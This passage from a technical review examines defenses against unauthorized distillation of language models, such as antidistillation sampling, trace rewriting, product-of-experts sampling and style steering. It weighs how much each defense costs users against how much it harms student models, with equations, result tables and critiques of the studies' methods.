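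Training on traces also takes more computing power. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained students of five sizes on each set. The reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times longer. After training on 1.3 million general prompts, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.3 percent on open-ended math with traces and 45.0 percent without. But a rival with a fixed amount of computing power could do at least as well by training a larger student without traces. The 7-billion student without traces slightly outscored a 1.5-billion student with them, and took less computing power to train. When trained only on math, the smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 9.2 percent with traces and 14.5 percent without.

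Format isn't quite the only thing Boizard and colleagues varied, though they describe it that way, because the teacher is also correct more often with its reasoning mode on. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its AIME 2024 scores as 85.7 percent with reasoning and 40.1 percent without. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both students the same written solutions.

### Nine alterations of the same text

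Jiang, who started this debate with the dual-use dilemma, used plainer outputs. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, ran with its reasoning mode off, so it wrote no separate reasoning trace but could still show its working in the answer. It answered 3,000 math problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang saved the 10,000 responses, applied each of nine defenses to them separately, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set.

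Three of the defenses had another model paraphrase each response, with increasing freedom. Three replaced 5, 15 or 30 percent of the responses with plausible wrong ones that the teacher wrote on request. One removed the working, and two cut responses off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. For each benchmark, Jiang computes a distillation effectiveness (DE) and a distillation cost (DC) from the scores *S*:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})} \qquad \mathrm{DC} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

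A provider wants both DE and DC to be low. A DE of 1 means the defense had no effect on the student, and a DC of 0 means it did not change the quality of the teacher's answers.

| Defense | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Full paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
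| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75.2 |

HumanEval+ has 164 Python problems. On MT-Bench, a model grades replies to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. Most of the teacher scores here are derived from the DC values that Jiang reports. Only one of the 27 pairings of a defense with a benchmark shows a large effect on the student, whose math score falls when the working is removed. Every other DE is at least 0.93. Many of the small differences mean little. With full paraphrasing, the student solved eight more problems out of 500 than with no defense, and the rise in code from 91.5 to 93.9 percent is four problems out of 164.

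These results appear to go beyond the trade-off claim. With 30 percent wrong answers, the teacher's users lost 18.4 points in math and the student lost 1.2, a break-even ratio far below 1. Such a defense would hurt the provider's customers while barely affecting its rival.

But DE compares the defended student only with the undefended one, so it can't show how much either learned. A student that began at 67 percent and stayed there gets the same DE as one that climbed to 67 from 20. Jiang gives no score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 75.5 percent on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. If the two tests are roughly comparable, the undefended student learned no math from its teacher and may have lost some. Paraphrasing can't remove a benefit that the original text didn't provide, so the math scores for paraphrased and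 poisoned text are very weak evidence of whether those defenses work.

The evidence of learning looks stronger for code. The untuned model scored 84.8 percent on HumanEval. Jiang's students scored between 89.0 and 93.9 percent on HumanEval+, a harder version with more tests per problem, so they probably did learn from the teacher's code despite every defense.

Another difficulty is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and graded the MT-Bench replies. Jiang acknowledges that the judge may favor its own family but argues that the bias is equal in every experiment. It probably isn't, because only the paraphrase students trained on text in the judge's own wording, and the full paraphrase got the highest MT-Bench score. The student was also a copy of the model that wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them unusually easy to learn from. *TraceForge* (2026) shows that rewording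 text into a style familiar to the student can help. Its student learned slightly more from such traces than from the teacher's own.

### A rewording that did lower scores

Jiang expected any faithful rewording to teach a student about as well as the original. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, found one that teaches less well. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from long reasoning traces and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it, but leaves the final answer unchanged.

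Qwen2.5-14B, trained on about 17,000 original traces, scored 43.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 55.6 on LiveCodeBench. When trained on the reworded traces, it scored 25.8 and 44.0. Students of other sizes also scored lower on every benchmark with the reworded traces, though the 32-billion-parameter student lost only 3 points on MATH-500. Most of the 31 people surveyed thought the reworded traces were about as informative as the originals.

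This is a real but limited counterexample to the generalization about paraphrase, since customers lose no accuracy and, by their own account, little information. The questionnaire asked people which version seemed more informative, which doesn't establish that they could follow or check the reworded version as easily. The students also trained on the reworded traces without processing them further. A rival who noticed the pattern could have another model move each conclusion back after its reasoning, which Ding and colleagues didn't test.

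### The teacher's score after stripping

Jiang's best evidence for the trade-off claim is the defense that removes the working. It cut the student's math score by more than half and the teacher's from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Jiang concludes that the defense hurts users as much as attackers.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the method. According to Jiang, the teacher writes its full response first, and the defense then edits the stored text. MATH-500 checks only whether the final answer is equivalent to the correct one. If the teacher worked out that the answer was 42, deleting the working should leave "42", so the score should stay at 78.4. Jiang's only explanation is that the defense destroys the reasoning content.

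At least three things could have gone wrong, with different consequences:

- The stripped answers may have been correct but in a form that the grading program didn't recognize. The cost to someone who wanted only the answer would then be zero.
- The stripping program may have cut out or garbled many of the answers. The student would then have trained on damaged data, and its fall to 31.4 percent would partly reflect that.
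- Jiang may have had the teacher answer again without any working, contrary to the description. The loss of accuracy would then be genuine, because models get fewer hard problems right when they can't write out steps.

The teacher's score on HumanEval+ fell from 98.8 to about 91.5 percent with comments removed. Removing comments shouldn't stop a program from working, so this smaller oddity suggests that the text was damaged.

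The conclusion depends on which of these explanations is right. This defense has an average DC of 0.311 over the three benchmarks, almost all of it from math. If the math DC were zero, the average would be 0.032, about the same as for the lightest paraphrase. Customers who wanted the working would still lose it, but the defense would then combine a large effect on the student with a small loss for users, which Jiang says no defense achieved.

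The 31.4 percent score also overstates the protection. Jiang notes that it is well below what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored before any training, and suggests that bare answers taught the student to skip steps it could already write. A rival who saw this would discard the answers and use the untuned model, so the rival would lose only what the student could have learned from the teacher.

Jiang lists two limits besides the use of a single pair of Qwen models. The study tested only one size of training set, and its attacker was naive, asking each question once and using every response. A more skilled attacker could filter out wrong answers or have the student write its own working toward the correct ones. Most defenses failed even against the naive attacker, which strengthens the evidence that they don't work, but stripping might not hold up as well against a more skilled one.

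### Explanations from commercial models

In an appendix to *The Distillation Game*, Allouah and colleagues compared answers with explanations, using a student that had much more to learn. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from three commercial models. The appendix text calls these outputs reasoning traces, but the introduction and the caption of the accompanying chart call them summaries. They were probably summaries, because the paper also says the companies behind these models restrict access to full traces.

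| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview outputs | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 outputs | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini outputs | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The untuned model scored below 1 percent on grade-school problems, so it probably often failed to give an answer in a form the grader could read. Some of the rise to over 50 percent may therefore come from learning to give answers in that form. But the student trained on questions and final answers could have learned that too, and it reached only 3.43 percent. Most of the difference must come from the intermediate steps, as the theory of intermediate results predicts.

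In the paper's main experiments, the same student scored about 57 percent on GSM8K after training on the full traces of an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its score after training on the commercial outputs was within a few points of that. If those outputs were summaries, summarizing did almost nothing to limit what the student learned about solving these problems, although the teachers also differed.

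The results on MATH were much weaker. The student scored 11.25 percent when trained on final answers alone, and adding explanations raised that by 0.8 to 5.1 points. Training on full traces from the open teacher, which scores about 62 percent, brought the student only to about 15 percent. The explanations may have been too condensed for harder problems, but the poor result with full traces suggests that this small student couldn't have used much more detail.

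### Math and code

Some of the apparent difference between code and math in Jiang's results comes from the defenses. Students kept learning to program whatever the defense did, but when Jiang asked the teacher for deliberately wrong programs, many of them still passed the tests. Replacing 30 percent of responses lowered the teacher's HumanEval+ score by only about 1 percent, compared with 23.5 percent in math. The poisoned code was mostly good, so the student's score of 93.9 is weak evidence of how well students learn from bad examples.

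Paraphrasing is a better test because it did break some of the programs. At full strength, it lowered the teacher's score on HumanEval+ by 11.6 points, to about 87, while the student's score fell by 1.3 points, to 90.2. A broken program fails the customer who receives it, but the student trains on 3,000 programming tasks, and what the correct programs have in common can outweigh the scattered errors.

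But HumanEval+ tests only short functions, whose logic is clear from the code. Harder programming is more like math, in that a finished contest program contains the algorithm but not the reasoning that led to it. Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B-Base on math traces raised its LiveCodeBench score by 17.6 points, while training it on written solutions raised the score by only 2.8. Ding and colleagues found that rewording the traces lowered both programming and math scores.

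### What answers and explanations do to the three claims

The claim that any useful output contains some training signal includes bare answers, but how much they teach a student model depends heavily on the task. Short factual answers improved LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, while final answers taught Llama-3.2-3B almost nothing about grade-school math. Training on final answers worsened Jiang's student model, which could already solve many problems by writing out steps. The claim is much better supported for explanations, which raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy above 50 percent on the same grade-school problems.

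The trade-off claim depends on how much of the work an explanation leaves out. A written solution to a problem like Jack's contains nearly the whole calculation, so a student can learn about as much from a short explanation as from a long trace. A tidy solution to an AIME problem omits the false starts and checks the teacher went through to find it. The student trained on such solutions gained 2.3 points, compared with 51.3 from full traces. A provider can therefore explain its answers to hard problems and still withhold most of what a passive student would learn from the full traces. Customers lose little if they want to understand the solution, but more if they want to see how someone would think of it.

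How well a model can be copied from its outputs depends on the student model as well as the text. Training on full traces brought a strong 14-billion-parameter model close to its teacher in math. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of three commercial models scored only 12 to 16 percent on MATH, about the same as when it was trained on the traces of a small open teacher. A rival with a better starting model would probably gain more from the same commercial outputs, but Allouah and colleagues trained only the 3-billion-parameter model on them.

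## Outputs chosen to be hard to learn from

Most questions have many good answers. Jack's mileage can be calculated as 37,000 × 3 × 9 or as 27 four-month periods at 37,000 miles each, and the explanation can be terse or chatty. Most readers would be happy with any of these. Jiang's defenses altered responses without estimating how much a student model would learn from each version. A provider could make that estimate and serve the good response from which a student would learn least. If equally good responses differ enough in how much a student learns from them, the trade-off claim is false.

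### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

*Antidistillation Sampling* applies this idea one token at a time. A language model normally draws its next token at random according to the probabilities it computes. The defense adjusts those probabilities to favor tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The provider estimates this with a proxy student, a small open model with parameters θ_P. It also chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does on the skill to be protected, such as the proxy's total penalty on a collection of worked math solutions. Suppose the proxy takes one small training step, of size α, on a candidate token. Its parameters become

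$$\theta_P^{+} = \theta_P + \alpha\,\nabla \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$$

and its loss changes by

$$\Delta(x_{t+1}) = \ell(\theta_P^{+}) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

A positive Δ means that learning this token makes the proxy worse at math, which is what the provider wants. But computing Δ directly would take a training step and a pass through the whole math collection for each token in the vocabulary, at every position.

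A shortcut makes the method practical. For very small steps, Δ divided by α approaches an inner product, which measures how far two directions agree:

$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\rangle$$

An inner product is the same in either order. So the effect of learning the token on the proxy's math equals the effect of worsening the proxy's math on the probability of the token. The second effect is cheap to measure for all tokens at once, because it only requires comparing the proxy with a slightly worse copy of itself. The procedure is:

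1. Before serving any customer, compute the gradient *g* = ∇ℓ(θ_P) and save a second copy of the proxy with parameters θ_P + *hg*, where *h* is small (0.0001 in the experiments). This copy is slightly worse at math.
2. At each position, run the teacher and both copies of the proxy on the text so far.
3. For every candidate token, compute how much more likely the worse copy finds it:

$$\hat\Delta(x_{t+1}) = \frac{\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P + hg) - \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{h}$$

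4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x_{t+1})\right)$$

θ_T stands for the teacher's parameters, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The strength setting λ controls how much weight the estimate gets. When λ is zero, the teacher samples as usual.

Suppose the teacher assigns "so" and "then" a probability of 40 percent each, with τ = 1. If the adjustment is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favor of "then". A word with a probability of one in a million would need an adjustment of about 13 to become as likely as an unadjusted "so". At low strength, the method therefore chooses mostly among words the teacher might have used anyway, but at high strength it can produce nonsense.

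The original experiments on antidistillation sampling used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the defense had to work on a model from another family. The baseline was raising the temperature, which also spoils training data by making the text more random. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher's accuracy was 70 percent, whereas raising the temperature did so only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

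That is much better than adding noise, but customers still get much less accurate answers. In later tests by Allouah and colleagues, the same teacher solved 87 percent of GSM8K problems without a defense.

The sample traces deteriorate as λ rises. At a setting where the teacher was 82 percent accurate, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet was easy to follow, apart from a subtraction error and a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, the reasoning about a painter's sales consisted of disconnected words and an apology that the model's main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, followed by a clean, correct solution. At 28 percent, the text was mostly fragments in several languages.

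Accuracy can survive this partly because of how researchers measure it. Allouah and colleagues, who follow the original setup, add a short prompt for the final answer after the trace and give the model up to 32 more tokens to answer. A model that can solve the problem may still answer "1200" after a page of gibberish.

### Training the teacher to be unhelpful

Antidistillation sampling needs a proxy model running alongside the teacher whenever the teacher generates text. *DOGe* instead builds the defense into the teacher's weights by retraining only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. One part of the training objective keeps correct solutions likely, and another rewards token probabilities that differ from a proxy student's. A mask switches off the second part for tokens in the final answer, so that part applies only to the reasoning steps.

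After 100 steps of defensive training on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 1.5 points on that benchmark and 0.8 on MATH, and lost 2.4 on a set of commonsense science questions. Among the student models trained on its outputs, Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH. Gemma-3-1B lost 39 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, even though the defensive training used only math.

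But the paper is inconsistent about which baseline these students did worse than. The description of the metrics compares them with students of an undefended teacher, while the caption to the main results describes the comparison model as an untrained student. If the caption is right, a rival could keep the untrained model, as with Jiang's stripped answers. There is also little room to raise the strength setting, because at about three times the default, the accuracy of both the teacher and the student fell to nearly zero.

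Customers would also notice the changes, which the paper describes as imperceptible to genuine users. The paper's example of a success contains many more negative and low-confidence words, along with redundant checks, so someone reading the solution to decide whether to trust it would see doubts about correct steps. In an example the paper calls a rare failure, the reasoning mixes languages and makes no sense, though the answer is right.

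### Rewriting for obscurity

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the teacher's finished solution. They also tried using gradients to find damaging word substitutions, but written instructions worked better. The simplest instruction was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the final answer.

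The researchers found a more effective instruction by having a language model propose new ones over five rounds, based on how earlier ones had scored. For each candidate, they rewrote traces for 100 GSM8K problems, trained three proxy students on them and measured how much accuracy the students lost. The winning instruction asks for "esoteric, formal, and densely technical" wording that will be hard for anyone but a specialist to follow, and it doesn't mention distillation.

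| Percent correct after training on | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 57.7 | 74.9 | 15.4 | 44.2 |
| Rewritten traces | 8.6 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Final answers only | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 10.4 |

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8 to 91.6 percent, while the student lost 49 points. If customers wanted only correct answers, these results would refute the trade-off claim.

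Users gained because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was a much larger model that corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But rewriting harmed students even when the rewriter was no stronger than the teacher. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy slipped only to 88.1 percent, while the accuracy of the student, Llama-3.2-3B, fell to 30.2 percent. With the 120-billion-parameter model in both roles, the teacher's accuracy went from 93.5 to 93.3 percent and the student's from 54.5 to 19.9 percent.

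The rewritten traces are less clear to readers, as the instruction asks. Ma and colleagues had a language model grade 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 on coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83, compared with 4.01 for the originals, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. These scores are good evidence that the rewrites aren't gibberish, but weak evidence that ordinary people can follow them, because the grader was a language model that has read a great deal of technical prose.

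Allouah and colleagues then examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published for training. The median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and 72 percent of the rewrites had five words or fewer. The median rewrite was 27 characters long, so many are probably formulas written without spaces. On Jack's problem, such a rewrite might read "37000×3×9=999000". That would be enough for someone who already understands why to multiply those numbers, but a pupil would learn little from it. The quality grades came from MATH traces, so they don't apply to these GSM8K rewrites.

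The lengths also suggest that students trained on the rewrites scored only slightly higher than those trained on bare answers because most of the steps were gone. Another of Ma and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they told the teacher to solve the problems in esoteric language from the start, without a separate rewrite, its traces taught students almost as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that a model has to reason well first and degrade the result afterward. But the difficult vocabulary may have done little in either case, and the rewriter may have removed steps the teacher had to write out to reach its answers. Either way, this is closer to the case in which theory already allows a defense, where a customer who wants only the answer loses nothing if the steps are deleted, than to a choice among equally good explanations.

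### A game between teacher and student

The main results for all three defenses come from students that trained on every output they received and weighted them all equally, but a rival has no reason to train this way. Allouah and colleagues model a game in which the teacher decides which outputs to release and the student then decides which of those to emphasize.

Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be the learning value of output *y* for prompt *x*. Three probability distributions over outputs matter. The original teacher follows π_ref and the defended teacher follows π_rel. The student trains on a reweighted mixture, π_eff. The distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

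$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)}$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as π favors outputs that π′ makes rare. Each side has a budget, averaged over prompts:

$$D(\pi_{\text{rel}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon \qquad D(\pi_{\text{eff}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

The fidelity budget ε limits how far the defended teacher may stray from the original. The adaptation budget ρ limits how selective the student can be, and a passive student has ρ = 0. The student tries to maximize the average learning value of what it trains on, and the teacher moves first and tries to keep that maximum low:

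$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Their main theorem gives each side's best response when the other side's behavior is fixed:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v} \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

The student multiplies each output's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's learning value, while the teacher uses a factor that shrinks exponentially with it. When the budgets bind, the constants η and λ take the values that use up the full budgets.

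The proof takes one line of algebra. For a given prompt, let *Z* be the number that makes the student's weights add up to 1. Then any alternative mixture π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}}) = \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{\eta}D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{eff}}^{*})$$

The left side is the student's learning value minus a penalty for departing from what the teacher released. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*_eff, so no other mixture does better. The proof of the teacher's half of the theorem is the same with the signs reversed.

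Antidistillation sampling fits this framework. If *v* measures how much a training step on an output would lower the proxy's loss, antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's best-response rule token by token.

### How much each side can gain

The theorem gives the form of the best responses but not their size. The approximation below is this report's own, not Allouah and colleagues', and applies when both budgets are small.

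Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of learning value among the teacher's possible outputs for the same prompt, with the variance σ² averaged over prompts. For small λ, the factor e^(−λv) changes each output's probability by a proportion of about −λ(*v* − mean). The average learning value therefore falls by λ times the average of (*v* − mean)², which is λσ². The divergence this uses up is about λ²σ²/2. Setting that equal to ε gives λ = √(2ε)/σ, so

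$$\text{loss from the defense} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon} \qquad \text{gain from reweighting} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$$

With σ = 1 and ε = ρ = 0.02, both come to 0.2, and the student recovers everything the defense removed. The theorem shows why: if the student sets η equal to λ, its factor e^(ηv) cancels the teacher's e^(−λv) and leaves the original distribution. A teacher that anticipates this could also try to narrow the spread of *v*, but for small budgets this has only a second-order effect.

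The trade-off claim depends on σ and on the student's freedom to select. If every good answer to a question teaches about the same amount, σ is close to zero, the defender gains almost nothing by choosing among answers, and the claim holds. If good answers differ widely in how much they teach, a defender can greatly reduce what a passive student learns while barely changing the text, but an adaptive student can also gain more by selecting.

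Three things limit that selection in practice. The student has to estimate *v*, and it recovers less if the estimate is poor. Its collection is also finite, and favoring some outputs shrinks the effective sample. If learning values follow a bell curve, reweighting with budget ρ leaves a share e^(−2ρ) of that sample. This is 96 percent when ρ is 0.02 and about 14 percent when ρ is 1, so in the second case the student would need about seven times as many outputs to compensate. Most important, reweighting can't restore what the teacher never released. If a rewriter has reduced every solution in a collection to a two-word formula, there may be few good explanations left to emphasize.

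The assumption of small budgets is also restrictive, because divergence adds up over the length of a response. A defense that adds 0.01 of divergence per token adds 3 over 300 tokens. The formulas remain exact at that size if learning values follow a bell curve with the same spread for every prompt, but they may not. The formulas also measure *v*, which doesn't translate directly into benchmark points.

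A deeper problem is that ε measures closeness to the original teacher rather than usefulness. Suppose a teacher gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time, and a defended version raises this to 10 percent while changing nothing else. The divergence is only about 0.02, yet customers get twice as many wrong answers. Now suppose the defended version always explains its answers in a clear style that the original used once in a million responses. The divergence is about 13.8, and customers may be better off. The size of ε therefore doesn't show whether a defense harms customers.

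### What happens when the student adapts

Allouah and colleagues also used the game to design a cheaper defense. They assume that a student learns most from outputs the teacher finds much more likely than a proxy student does, and so take *v* to be log π_ref − log π_stu, where π_stu is the proxy's distribution. Putting this into the teacher's best response, with γ in place of λ, gives

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

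This is a product of experts, in which a token is likely only if both models give it a reasonably high probability. In practice, the defense combines the two models' predictions at each token, which requires no gradients.

The tests used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original work on antidistillation sampling. For each defense, one student weighted all the traces equally, while an adaptive student gave more weight to those that seemed most likely to improve its performance on held-out problems. The adaptive student made no extra queries and didn't alter the traces.

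| Percent correct | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defense | 87.22 | about 57 | 56.74 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.13 | about 34 | 51.50 |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.61 | about 39 | 49.46 |
| MATH, no defense | 61.78 | 15.17 | 15.29 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.16 | 8.96 | 13.45 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.07 | 9.00 | 12.92 |

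On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling makes the passive student lose 23 points while the teacher loses 5. The adaptive student loses only about 5 points, roughly as much as the teacher. With product-of-experts sampling, the teacher loses 5.6 points and the adaptive student loses 7.3. Most of the apparent evidence against the trade-off claim therefore came from assuming that the student wouldn't choose among its training examples.

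The adaptive student has the advantage of using held-out problems to decide what to emphasize, but this reweighting seems to undo the defense's damage rather than improve training in general, because it didn't help at all without a defense. In a separate run, simple cleaning, which removed traces with obvious repetition or text in an unexpected script, raised the passive student's accuracy by only 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for product-of-experts sampling. The adaptive student still beat the cleaned version by more than 12 points in both cases. Allouah and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what a rival could recover, since a rival could do more than reweight.

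The MATH results point the same way but are much noisier. The passive score for product-of-experts sampling averages 9 points over three runs, with a standard error of 2.9. With adaptation, the defenses lowered the student's score by 1.8 and 2.4 points, each less than two standard errors, and the teacher's by 0.6 and 1.7. These drops are too small for their ratios to mean much. The student's score also had little room to fall. In the separate test on commercial models' outputs, the same student scored 11.25 percent on MATH after training on final answers alone. That is higher than either passive score here, so a rival could have done better by discarding the defended traces and keeping only the answers.

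The two defenses differ in adaptive accuracy on GSM8K by only about one standard error, but they differ more in speed. Antidistillation sampling took 2.9 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K, and product-of-experts sampling took 1.6 times as long. Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to the choice of proxy. With a smaller proxy from the same family and the strength setting unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 percent. Retuning the setting brought the teacher back to 82 percent, and the student then scored 40 percent when passive and 52 percent when adaptive.

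Product-of-experts sampling also produced better-rated traces than antidistillation sampling on both benchmarks in the readability comparison described earlier, and its ratings were much closer to the undefended teacher's. On a GSM8K problem about how many seats on a plane will stay empty, the undefended teacher works out the answer several times, with many remarks like "Let me double-check". Product-of-experts sampling gives four numbered steps and the answer. The trace from antidistillation sampling repeats the word "raid" and garbled pieces of the question.

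That four-step solution is close to what this approach was meant to produce, a response that a reader might like at least as much as the original but that may teach a student less. Ding and colleagues found that a rewording that removed such self-corrections and made other changes lowered students' scores. On GSM8K, though, the benefit left after adaptation is about 7 points, and the defended teacher also gets more answers wrong.

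### A trained adapter and a change of style

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, call correct answers that follow incoherent reasoning "anti-distillation hacking". Their defense leaves the teacher unchanged and adds a small trained adapter that corrects its token scores. During training, they temporarily shift a proxy student in a direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. They train the adapter to move the teacher's predictions toward those of the worsened proxy, but only among tokens to which the proxy assigns high probability. Other terms in the training objective keep the adjusted predictions close to the teacher's originals. A strength setting from 0 to 1 scales the correction when the model is in use.

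The adapter is fast because it needs the proxy only in training. A batch of responses took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 for the bare teacher and 89.2 for antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 79 to 80 percent on GSM8K, a passive student scored 47.7 percent after training on the adapter's traces and 50.8 percent after training on traces from antidistillation sampling. But in Allouah and colleagues' tests, a passive student scored only about 34 percent after training on antidistillation sampling traces from a similarly accurate teacher. Antidistillation sampling was evidently much weaker in Dao and colleagues' setup, so the adapter's three-point lead there is not strong evidence that it is the better method.

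Adaptation weakened this defense too. Dao and colleagues trained the student without the fifth of the traces that were least predictable under its base model. At the defense's strongest setting, where the teacher scored 65 percent, this raised the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6 percent. At the mildest setting, where the teacher scored near 90 percent, it changed the student's score by less than a point.

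On GSM8K, a language model graded the adapter's text as more fluent than that of antidistillation sampling. Dao and colleagues also ran a blinded audit of the reasoning in 50 traces from each method, at about the same teacher accuracy. They judged 36 of the adapter's traces strictly valid, compared with 31 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Some invalid traces may reflect the teacher's own mistakes. Still, a customer who relied on the adapter's working would have received flawed reasoning in more than a quarter of these solutions, which neither accuracy nor fluency scores would reveal.

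Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, use no proxy student. Earlier evidence suggests that much of what a student gains from a teacher's reasoning comes from imitating its style, so they try to corrupt that style. They have the teacher answer a set of prompts normally and again in a chosen style, then average the difference in its internal activations between the two sets of answers. Adding a scaled version of this average to the activations while the teacher writes pushes it toward the chosen style.

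The system switches among four styles from one request to the next, so that a collector can't easily learn to recognize and remove a single pattern. One style uses dense technical terms, another includes a false start and its correction, a third adds a digression into an irrelevant problem, and the fourth reads like someone thinking aloud in informal prose. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that answers mostly stay correct and that student models from several families learn less.

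This defense also differs from the others in giving altered text only to users whom a detector suspects of collecting data for distillation. Everyone else gets the ordinary response, so they lose nothing however bad the altered text is. This avoids the trade-off claim without refuting it, because the reader and the student no longer receive the same output. The protection depends on the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but do not build. If the detector errs, an honest customer could get false starts and digressions without being told why, or a collector could get the teacher's unaltered responses.

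## Whether people and trained models use the same features of a text

The dual-use argument assumes that readers and student models benefit from the same things in a text, which may be false. A pupil who reads Jack's solution learns why a year has three four-month periods. Gradient training changes a student model's parameters in response to anything that helps predict the next token, including patterns no person would notice. If a provider could separate those patterns from the meaning, it could disrupt them without changing what the text tells a reader.

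Researchers have found data that teaches a model well but is useless to people, as well as data that is useful to people but hard for a model to learn from. Only the second kind counts against the argument, which says that useful outputs are training data, not that all training data is useful.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

Changing the pixels of a dog photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier label it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes work because they alter real patterns in the data that people don't perceive.

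They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

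A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training uses any useful features that lower the loss, so it doesn't favor the ones people see.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much a classifier could learn from non-robust features alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. A person would see a dog labeled "cat" and think the label was wrong. The researchers trained new classifiers on the relabeled pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

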